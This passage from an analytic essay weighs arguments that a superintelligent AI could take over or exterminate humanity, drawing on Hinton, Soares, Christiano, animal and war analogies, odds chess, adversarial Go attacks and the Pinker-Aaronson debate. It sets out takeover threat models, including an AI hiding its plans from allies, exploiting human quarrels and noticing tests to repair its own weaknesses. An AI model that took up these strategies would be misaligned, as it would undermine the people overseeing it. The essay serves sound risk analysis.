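The fact that adults look after toddlers doesn't show that a superintelligence would look after humans, because the reasons adults do so may not apply to an AI. Adults care for children because evolution shaped them to, because other people brought them up to, and because the law punishes those who don't. An AI has no evolutionary history of raising young, so any goodwill toward humans would have to come from another source. Hinton, whom Ma quotes, says that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not human well-being.

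Hinton wants developers to make AI care about people as a mother cares about her baby. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, according to Egan. He told Zhao that December that a huge amount of evolution went into letting the baby control the mother. She can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton thinks technology leaders imagine being the boss of a brilliant assistant, whereas he compares humans to the baby.

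He fully accepts the capability claim. He told Zhao that an AI much smarter than people would be able to take over if it wanted to, so the task is to make it not want to. The toddler comparison is his reason for giving up on control, and he would rely on the maternal proposal instead.

A mother's care also has to last. An AI might be able to rewrite its own code and delete the part that makes it care. Hinton told Zhao that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know this would be bad for the child. By October 2026 he seems to have treated this as more of an open problem. *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife he questioned whether developers could make an AI protective in a way that would survive such changes. He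 told The Telegraph there that "we're toast" if AI doesn't really care about people.

Hinton's argument about mothers shows that an agent can have the power to change its own motives without wanting to use it. But the argument assumes that the AI already cares in the right way. If its care starts out slightly wrong, the same reasoning implies that it will protect the mistake. Hinton also says only that most AI mothers would keep the instinct. When Zhao raised the possibility of a rogue one, Hinton said that other AI mothers would have to restrain it, which works only if the rogue hasn't already gained a decisive advantage over them.

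Nobody knows how to build such an AI, as Hinton admits. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to state what it would require. The AI could pursue its own goals, but no gain could make it worthwhile to cross the boundary set by its care for humans. This is stricter than an ordinary penalty, since an AI that loses a thousand points for harming someone still comes out ahead if the harm earns it five thousand. The AI would also have to recognise what counts as harm, which a rule about priorities doesn't teach it.

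### Objections to an AI mother

Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls Hinton's proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Boran cites Fortune's remark that Hinton would give AI the qualities of traditional femininity. That wording is Rogelberg's paraphrase, but "maternal instincts" is Hinton's own phrase. The objection to the metaphor is fair, but it does little to weaken the proposal, which would be the same if Hinton had talked about fathers or nurses.

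Boran and Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, also question whether a maternal instinct exists. This matters more, because Hinton uses mothers as proof that dependable care is possible. If mothers' care varies a lot and depends on support from other people, the example is weaker than he suggests. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose criticism Boran summarises, argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have, so a machine could at best simulate caring. Boran adds that a simulation might not last when the incentives change. Thagard is right that developers can't copy the hormones, so a mother's reliability is no evidence that a machine would be reliable, although something else might do the same job as the hormones.

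Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, rejects his casting of AI as a mother and humans as her baby. Egan reports that she called the proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that she described AI as a rapidly evolving tool when she and Hinton appeared together at Ai4 a year later. If AI stays a tool, it needs no maternal instincts, because it has no wishes to restrain. Hinton is talking about systems with intentions, so they disagree about what developers will build as well as how people should treat it. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, proposed at the 2025 conference that humans and AIs should form collaborative relationships, but this leaves open why the stronger partner would keep collaborating.

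Li's worry about agency points to a problem with the claim that babies control their mothers. A baby's control covers only its immediate needs. It can get milk at three in the morning, but it can't choose where the family lives or stop its mother from moving abroad. Hinton says, in a line Boran quotes, that people can fire an assistant but "can't fire your mother". Being unable to fire the AI is what makes the arrangement a loss of control. If the arrangement were permanent, it would be a takeover in which people were safe and well fed, so Hinton's proposal is more a plan for surviving a takeover than for preventing one.

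Mothers and babies may not be the only model of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one. A cat gets its much more intelligent owner to buy food and open doors. But the owner decides when the cat goes to the vet, so the cat's control has the same limits as the baby's, and the example doesn't offer people anything better.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that caregiving aims to produce people who can themselves care for things and participate meaningfully in life. An AI that did everything for people would spoil them, and they might become passive and incapable. A good AI mother would presumably make them do some things for themselves. Even then, people might never become the equals of a superintelligence, though a human child eventually becomes its mother's equal.

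### A carer who doesn't care

An adult could kill toddlers without hating them. If the only adult in the house stopped buying food and went about their own business, the toddlers would die. Nate Soares makes a related argument about AI in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he considers what an AI would do if it were truly indifferent to humanity and all other sentient life.

Humans don't need an AI to feed them, so neglect alone wouldn't kill them. Soares argues that people would die as a side effect of the AI's use of resources, like the crabgrass on MIRI's construction site. The AI could burn living things for energy to do whatever it wants slightly faster. If it preferred to collect the Sun's energy, it might surround the Sun with machinery or take it apart, and the Earth would freeze. An indifferent AI could use both sources.

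Soares adds a reason why a superintelligence might kill people deliberately, rather than as a side effect, even if it didn't hate them. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks that getting rid of people would be easier than watching them forever.

Soares and Hinton agree that the remedy is to make AI care about humans. Soares says an AI that cared about humans and enjoyed having them around wouldn't kill them, just as horses survived the arrival of the car because some people like horses. But he believes that nobody knows how to make an AI care, and that getting it to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

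Christiano disputes this in the comments under the essay. He estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. So even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive could outweigh what the AI would gain by killing them. Soares's own rough figure for living things also suggests a small gain. He recalls, without having checked it for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area.

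Soares replies that the essay is only about an AI that doesn't care at all, and doesn't argue that AIs will be like that. The essay succeeds on that narrow question, since a completely indifferent AI has no reason to give up even ten days of sunlight. But it is incomplete as an argument that people will probably die, because that depends on whether the AI is completely indifferent. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but expects it to make something else that suits its tastes better than real people do.

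Christiano still thinks the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths is closer to 50% than 99%, but the reasons are mostly different from Soares's. AIs at war with each other might seize resources in a hurry, and a fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't be sure of controlling them otherwise. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could keep people harmless with very little effort. This is a problem for the comparison with toddlers, because an adult who can easily control a toddler has no need to hurt it. The more an AI's advantage over humans resembles an adult's over a toddler, the less the AI would gain by killing people to defend itself.

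## Comparisons with animals, armies and chess

People who believe that a superintelligence could easily destroy humanity also compare humans to gorillas, to an army from an earlier century, and to someone playing chess against a computer. Many of these contests have happened, so we can check how they turned out.

### Gorillas and ants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attributes humans' dominance over gorillas, which are much stronger, to the human brain. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and Bostrom argues that the fate of people would likewise depend on a superintelligence. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses chimpanzees to answer the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term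 memory than people, even for sequences of digits, but he writes that they "survive only because we deign to allow it", so one species can dominate another without beating it at every mental task.

The facts broadly support Bostrom and Russell. Only a few hundred thousand gorillas are left, and people decide whether the gorillas' forests become farms. If governments wanted to exterminate gorillas, hunters could probably do it within a few decades, because gorillas are large, live in a small part of Africa, and breed slowly.

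But people haven't always had this power over gorillas. Human brains reached roughly their present size more than a hundred thousand years ago, and for most of the time since then gorillas had little to fear from people. Guns, farming and a population of eight billion changed that. Bostrom is right that this power ultimately came from intelligence, which made all of those possible, but it took thousands of generations to build up. An AI could skip much of that time by learning from what people have written down, though it would still need the equipment. Bostrom also points out that people have the advantage of making the first move, since they decide how to build the AI, while gorillas had no say in how humans evolved.

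Stephen Hawking used ants to explain how an AI could kill people without hating them. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) reports that he told Reddit users the real risk was competence rather than malice. He asked them to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill, and concluded, "Too bad for the ants" (reprinted by the Future of Life Institute).

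The comparison with ants drowned by a dam is mainly about motive. A beaver's dam can drown ants too, so their deaths aren't evidence of what intelligence can do. The flooding is also limited to the reservoir, and people have built tens of thousands of large dams without coming close to wiping out ants. To kill everyone by accident, an AI's projects would have to change the whole planet, as they do in MIRI's scenario about waste heat.

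However, a stronger species that keeps taking what it wants can unintentionally wipe out another, even one with billions of members. Billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America in the early 1800s, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. People had hunted them for food and cut down their forests, but hardly anyone had meant to exterminate them.

### Species that people have failed to wipe out

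One of Piper's readers in The Argument objects that if greater intelligence made it easy to kill every member of a species on purpose, malaria mosquitoes, rats, pigeons and poison ivy would be gone. People have a very strong reason to want the mosquitoes gone, since malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024 and infected 282 million, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026*. Yet of 53 countries that reported on insecticide resistance, 48 had mosquitoes that resist the main chemical used on bed nets.

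Mosquitoes survive human attempts to kill them through small size, large numbers and fast breeding, rather than intelligence. The few that survive an insecticide soon replace the rest. People have done much better against malaria than against mosquitoes. NDTV reports that the WHO has certified 47 countries and one territory as malaria-free, and many of them still have mosquitoes that could carry the disease.

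MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they have traps, poison and birth control. MIRI thinks people could probably engineer a disease that killed every rat if they weren't worried about the side effects. It also describes genetically modified male mosquitoes that have only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same, until there are too few females to keep the species going. MIRI wrote this in 2017 and malaria mosquitoes are still common, but that doesn't show they can't be exterminated, because people have never put anything like their full effort into it.

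The worry about side effects also protects rats better than it would protect people. Humans eat from the same fields as rats and catch some of the same diseases, so they have to be careful. An AI that doesn't eat or breathe would have less reason to be careful.

Cegłowski gives the example of emus. In a passage that the blog Global Nerdy reprints, he says that Australia sent motorised army units with machine guns mounted on pickup trucks to massacre emus in the 1930s, and that the birds responded with guerrilla tactics. The real campaign was much smaller. In November 1932 the army sent a major and two soldiers with two machine guns to Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus were eating the wheat. They once tried mounting a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't keep up with the birds and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. The emus split into small groups and ran. After five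 weeks the major claimed 986 confirmed kills, using ten rounds for each.

The failure of three men over five weeks is weak evidence about what a determined effort could do. Settlers had already wiped out the emus of Tasmania, which had no mainland to retreat to. In Western Australia, the government had much more success by paying for dead emus, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. The bounties worked because they recruited many people with guns who already lived near the birds.

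Smallpox is the best example of people deliberately getting rid of something everywhere. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. The WHO committed to worldwide eradication in 1959 and stepped up the campaign in 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it during the Cold War. Health workers searched for cases village by village and vaccinated everyone around each patient. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, 184 years after Jenner's test and 21 years after the worldwide commitment.

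Smallpox was a fairly easy target. The virus infected only humans, so it couldn't survive in animals and come back, and patients had an obvious rash. It has no intelligence, so the gap in intelligence between it and humans could hardly have been wider. Yet killing it off took people in dozens of countries decades, and two laboratories still keep samples.

Humans would be easier to exterminate than mosquitoes in some ways, because they are large and reproduce too slowly to evolve resistance in time. But they live across most of the world, as rats do, and unlike mosquitoes they could work out that something was trying to kill them and change their behaviour. The gorilla comparison is fairly good support for the claim that an AI could take over, because gorillas have lost control of their future. It is much weaker support for the claim that an AI could easily kill everyone, because people have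 found deliberate extermination slow and difficult even against opponents that can't think.

### Armies from different centuries

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to an army from the 1800s fighting a modern one. Yudkowsky has also compared it to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. A modern tank brigade would easily defeat William the Conqueror's army, as long as the brigade had fuel.

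But the tank crews are no more intelligent than William's knights, since people in 1066 had the same kind of brain as people today. The comparison changes the technology and keeps intelligence roughly equal. It shows that much better weapons win battles, which few people would deny, but the argument still has to show that greater intelligence would give an AI much better weapons.

MIRI tries to connect the two by pointing out that designing a rifle and aiming it are both cognitive tasks. It adds that even small differences in technology have given one group of humans a decisive advantage over another. But someone also has to make the rifle. A modern engineer who arrived alone in 1066 might know exactly how a rifle works. The engineer would still have to produce good steel, precise tools and reliable ammunition, and find a lord willing to pay for the work, and could die of an infection before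 finishing it.

An AI would be in a much better position than the engineer, because many factories now take orders by email. But people own those factories and can ask what an order is for. The AI would have no advantage in weapons until a person or machine had built what it designed.

The side with better weapons can still fail to achieve its aims. The United States fought the Taliban for twenty years with aircraft, drones and satellites that the Taliban couldn't match, but the Taliban took Kabul in 2021. This is only a partial counterexample, because the United States was trying to support a friendly government rather than kill everyone in Afghanistan. An attacker that didn't care about the population would have fewer constraints.

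### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

The conquest of Mexico looks like a real case of a small, superior force destroying a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and sixteen horses. By August 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which may have had 200,000 inhabitants.

There is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Mexica, who ruled the Aztec Empire. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but these weren't enough to defeat the Mexica, who drove them out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of them.

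Smallpox and local allies also helped the Spaniards recover. The disease reached the city later that year and killed a large part of the population, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. Many of the Spaniards were immune because they had survived it as children. Nobody had planned the epidemic or understood in 1520 how it spread. The Spaniards' allies included the people of Tlaxcala, who were old enemies of the Mexica, and people from other cities that resented paying the Mexica tribute. Tens of thousands of these allies joined the final siege, so most of the army that took Tenochtitlan was indigenous.

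The alliances are the part of this story that would transfer best to an AI. Working through interpreters, Cortés was good at exploiting quarrels that had started long before he arrived. An AI could speak each side's language, and it would find plenty of quarrels to exploit. But the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they expected to be better off, and for a while they did enjoy special privileges. An AI that planned to kill everyone, including its allies, would have to hide the plan from them.

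The conquest was also a takeover rather than an extinction. The indigenous population of central Mexico fell catastrophically over the following century, mainly because of disease, but more than a million people still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess separates skill from resources better than any war does, because both players start with the same pieces. Computers beat people so reliably that matches between them haven't interested spectators for more than twenty years, according to the blog of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. But an AI in conflict with humanity wouldn't start with equal resources, because people already have the armies, factories and power stations.

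A closer comparison is odds chess, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. The developers of the chess engine Leela have built versions for odds games, and more than a million games show roughly how much missing material its skill can make up for. The results depend on the players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. An international master is usually rated about 2400, and a grandmaster 2500 or more.

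Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a fairly strict test. Nineteen players at an Israeli chess club competed for prize money, each with ninety minutes plus thirty seconds per move. Leela ran on a home computer and moved at blitz speed, so it used far less time than they did. In the 31 games it started without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2321 who had all the pieces.

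Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, describes a harder handicap. Leela started without its queen against humans who started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over thirty games in a row. The masters did so badly that he gave them an extra second per move. Even then, several days passed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize.

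| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Each human's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rook | Average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| No rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| No queen (human has no knight) | Masters and grandmasters | Mostly 3 minutes, with no extra time | Over 86% of the points after 300 games |
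| No queen (human has no knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Leela does much worse at piece odds when the games are slow. Starting without a rook, it had a performance rating of 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters but 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Its developers estimate that in slow games an international master would break even against Leela if it started without a rook, and a strong grandmaster would break even if it started without a knight. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin has won a slow match against Leela at knight odds, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

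Time helps the humans because Leela relies on their mistakes to win these games. It can't get its rook back by force, so it keeps the position complicated, even if that means giving up more pawns. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds chess, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela from a rook up with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with 92%. People reliably make mistakes in complicated positions, and they make more of them in a hurry. By this analogy, an AI would do best in a fast, confusing crisis, and worse if people had months to think.

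The handicaps are also moderate. By the usual beginner's count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, each side starts with 39 points of material. A missing rook is 13% of that and a missing queen is 23%. Kaufman considers these values misleading at the start of a game, but they give a rough idea of the scale. A player with only a king can't win, however skilled, because a lone king can't give checkmate. So great skill can make up for a moderate disadvantage, but an AI that began with no physical resources would have to get some before its skill could win anything.

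People can also prepare for a particular engine. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win against Leela using a very old opening line, which worked because the knight-odds version doesn't avoid well-known openings. The player still needed an extra knight, but in Go, people have found a way to beat a superhuman program without a head start.

### A blind spot in a Go program

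In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant move that AlphaGo had not anticipated and followed with an error. His one win could be explained by his playing exceptionally well that day.

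The method that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe won nearly every time. They attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

1. They froze KataGo, so that it couldn't learn from its defeats.
2. The adversary played against it over and over. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than to copy it.
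3. While planning, the adversary could check which moves KataGo's neural network would favour in reply.
4. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this attack and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before.

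This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take a good home computer more than an hour each time. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned the trick. Playing online without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

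This result is a counterexample to a strict reading of premise 2, because a much weaker player beat a much stronger one. But the win depended on a particular weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. People needed another program and a very large number of practice games to find it.

Defending KataGo proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

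- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The old adversary stopped winning, but a retrained one won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary then beat the final version in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo's training had taken. It won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions.
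- They trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of its games to a variant of the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues also found that any one fixed attack is easy to stop, but a new version soon gets through, even though a human beginner can easily learn to avoid all of them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports some progress with a network that combines two designs and cut an attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. A search for work from 2025 onwards found no newer attack or defence.

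Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies of the ring attack, told Scientific American that he had struggled to decide whether it still makes sense to call these programs superhuman. KataGo is far better than any human in ordinary games but worse than a beginner in one unusual kind of position. A superintelligence might have similar gaps, since its makers could test it on only a small fraction of the situations it would face.

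People could look for those gaps as Wang and colleagues did, because AI developers keep copies of their models and can test them as often as they can afford. But KataGo was not updated while the adversary practised, and it could not detect that it was being studied. A superintelligence might notice the tests or repair the weakness itself. An AI could also use the method against people. The adversary was a poor player that found a weakness in a much better one through practice, and an AI that talks to millions of people gets a lot of practice at persuading them.

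### What games leave out

Go and chess have fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. A program can also play as many practice games as its developers can pay for. AlphaGo's developers trained part of it on positions from thirty million games that it had played against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. These figures contradict MIRI's suggestion that AlphaGo had probably played about as many training games as Lee Sedol before their match.

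An AI couldn't practise destroying humanity thirty million times, as a chess engine can practise chess. It could practise some of the parts, such as breaking into copies of common software, but it would have only one real attempt at making everything work together. It would also have incomplete information about its opponent, whereas a chess engine always has the position of every piece.

Some of the differences would help the AI. Chess pieces can't change sides, so a player with only a king cannot get an army, but an AI could hire people or win them over. Chess players also know from the first move that they have an opponent, while people might not realize that an AI is their opponent until late in the conflict. Other differences would help people, who could bring in reinforcements or cut the power to the AI's computer. And a chess player only has to trap the king to win, whereas an AI that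 wanted to cause extinction would have to kill everyone.

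## Whether more intelligence brings more power

Premise 2, the step from intelligence to power, makes sense only if one agent can have much more intelligence than another.

### One quantity or many skills

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who warn about AI misunderstand intelligence. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and argued in writing instead. In a passage quoted by Alexander (2026) in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he complains that predictions of doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, which supposedly rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn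 much about the world only by observation and experiment.

In his answer of 6 October, Alexander says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point OpenAI's models will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no good argument for putting the limit just below human ability. He also points out that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the silly mistakes of smaller ones, such as failing to say how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could do that sum, and by autumn 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases.

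Alexander also makes a statistical argument. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He says researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across animal species. One of the studies he cites, by Reader, Hager and Laland, compared primate species by how often scientists had reported them using tools, inventing new behaviour or learning from each other. Species that ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the others. Newer AI models likewise beat older ones at translation, poetry and forecasting, often without special training in each.

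Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. He seems to have maintained his position on intelligence. Robbins (2026), judging the contest in Rand's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir, but deducts half of it because he needed fifty pages.

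An earlier version of this disagreement appears in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), which includes an essay by Pinker and Aaronson's reply. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI would bring "just better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

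The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by imagining an AI that thinks exactly as Einstein did but a thousand times faster. Given what physicists knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. Aaronson thought humans would soon have little intellectual work left beyond understanding and applying what the AIs produced.

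Pinker answered that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein believed that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself, and giving such advice in seconds would not make a machine wiser. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in searching through all possible scientific theories, because nearly all of them are wrong. Aaronson's reply, which seems right, was that the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's knack for knowing where to look before it is sped up.

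Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. Physical and biological processes limit how fast laboratories and clinical trials produce data, so scientists who think a thousand times faster won't make science a thousand times faster. The speedup depends on how much of the work is thinking. If a ten-year project consists of one year of thinking and nine years of experiments, thinking a thousand times faster would shorten it to just over nine years. With nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, it would take just over a year. Mathematics is almost entirely thinking, so we can infer little from a proof like the one for Navier–Stokes about how fast an AI could develop a drug or a weapon.

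A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson asked how Pinker could defend *g* in people and reject it for machines. Pinker replied that *g* measures differences among humans within the narrow range they occupy. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle". He thought "superintelligence" was like Superman's powers, which are easy to imagine but don't correspond to anything real.

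The car rating is also a good reply to Alexander's statistics. Each new GPT model used more computing power and data, and a bigger budget can improve every skill at once, as it does for cars. So the models' skills could rise together without any single thing called intelligence causing it.

Aaronson answered the Superman comparison with the example of the phone. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have doubted that a single device would ever play music, keep a diary, order food and do difficult sums, but phones now do all of these. A phone is a collection of separate mechanisms, as Pinker would expect, yet it still replaced the record player and the diary. Aaronson also gave reasons to think that human brains are far from the physical limit. The width of the birth canal restricted their size, they had to run on very little energy, and understanding algebraic number theory did not help our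 ancestors survive.

An AI could therefore be dangerous even if Pinker is right about what intelligence is. It would only need to be much better than people at each of the skills that matter in a conflict, such as persuasion, planning and engineering. But his view is a reason to check those skills one at a time. An AI that is far ahead of people at mathematics might be only slightly better than a good diplomat at telling whether a general is bluffing. Even a superhuman skill can have a serious weakness, as the Go program KataGo's did.

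### Clever people and powerful people

If more intelligence brings more power, intelligent people should tend to hold positions of power. Sweden has unusually good evidence on this, because for decades its army tested nearly every young man. The two-day examination, usually taken at age 18, included tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and an interview in which a psychologist judged traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The men took the tests before they had careers, so their later success can't have raised their scores.

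Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these records to the later jobs of 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. About 17% of the heads of large companies were in the top 4%, so men in the top 4% held roughly four times their share of these jobs.

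That advantage is real but not huge. The interview score predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. When Adams and colleagues combined both scores with height, the median large-company chief executive ranked in the top 5%. But for every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination than that median and did not run a large company during the seven-year study. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 0.1% for income, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay.

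The results for politicians are similar. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues studied more than 200,000 Swedish candidates, about 50,000 of whom won office. Average ability rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament. The politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so growing up in a privileged family can't be the whole explanation. Mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in elite professions such as medicine, so Sweden also has plenty of equally able people without political power.

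These studies can't show how much power ability would bring to someone who wanted power above everything else. According to Science Norway, Samuli Knüpfer and his co-authors suspect that many of the cleverest people don't want to be chief executives because of the pressure and uncertainty. An AI that was trying to gain power would presumably not be deterred by either. The army's test also sorted men into only nine bands, so it could not distinguish a once-in-a-century genius from anyone else in the top 4%.

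Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy. She knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence eventually beats an advantage in all the others. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Clever people often get rich by displaying their talent, as writers and comedians do, rather than by using it to make better decisions.

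In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania argues that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to matter, which could make its returns modest. Nearly any adult can understand that five times five is twenty-five, and a genius can't understand it any better. Hanania doubts that someone with an IQ of 160 has a better plan for bringing democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 120, and he thinks no amount of intelligence would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and move to America. He argues that people pay attention to the narrow range of problems in between, such as writing a great novel, because that is where they differ from each other.

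Hanania describes himself as a complete novice on AI and says his confidence in the essay is low. One difficulty for his argument is that a problem too hard for any human may not be too hard for an AI. Every mathematician who tried to solve Navier–Stokes had failed. In Grace's example, many people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty eight, a few can solve nines, and nobody can solve a ten. An AI that solves tens is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it can solve problems that all of humanity could not. This can happen when a result depends on one very good mind, but it is much less likely when the work needs a hundred thousand people.

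Diminishing returns also matter less in a contest. A fork can't get much better than forks already are, so Grace would expect an AI to improve forks very little. But a chess player doesn't need to play perfectly, only better than the opponent. Struggles for power are often like this, so a little extra skill can decide them even if both sides are already very good. The exception is a game like noughts and crosses, where the weaker side can learn to force a draw. People might be able to force a similar draw against an AI by locking a door or disconnecting a cable.

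Readers persuaded Hanania that killing people takes much less understanding of them than governing them does, as he acknowledged in a follow-up post. He had assumed that an AI would have to gain power through politics, which would require it to model how millions of people interact. He then preferred Pinker's argument about the pace of experiments, though he thought this pace would give people more time rather than make them safe.

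### How a narrow range can hide a strong effect

Defenders of premise 2 can reasonably reply that the Swedish evidence may be little help in judging the effects of large gaps in intelligence, because adults differ much less from one another than a person does from a chimpanzee. Similarly, being tall is a huge advantage in basketball, but height is a poor guide to which professionals will score the most points, because nearly all of them are tall.

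Statisticians call this range restriction, and there is a formula for it. Let *r* be the correlation between intelligence and power across the full range of minds, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Let *u* be the spread of intelligence in the group that someone actually studies, as a fraction of the full spread. The correlation within that group is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

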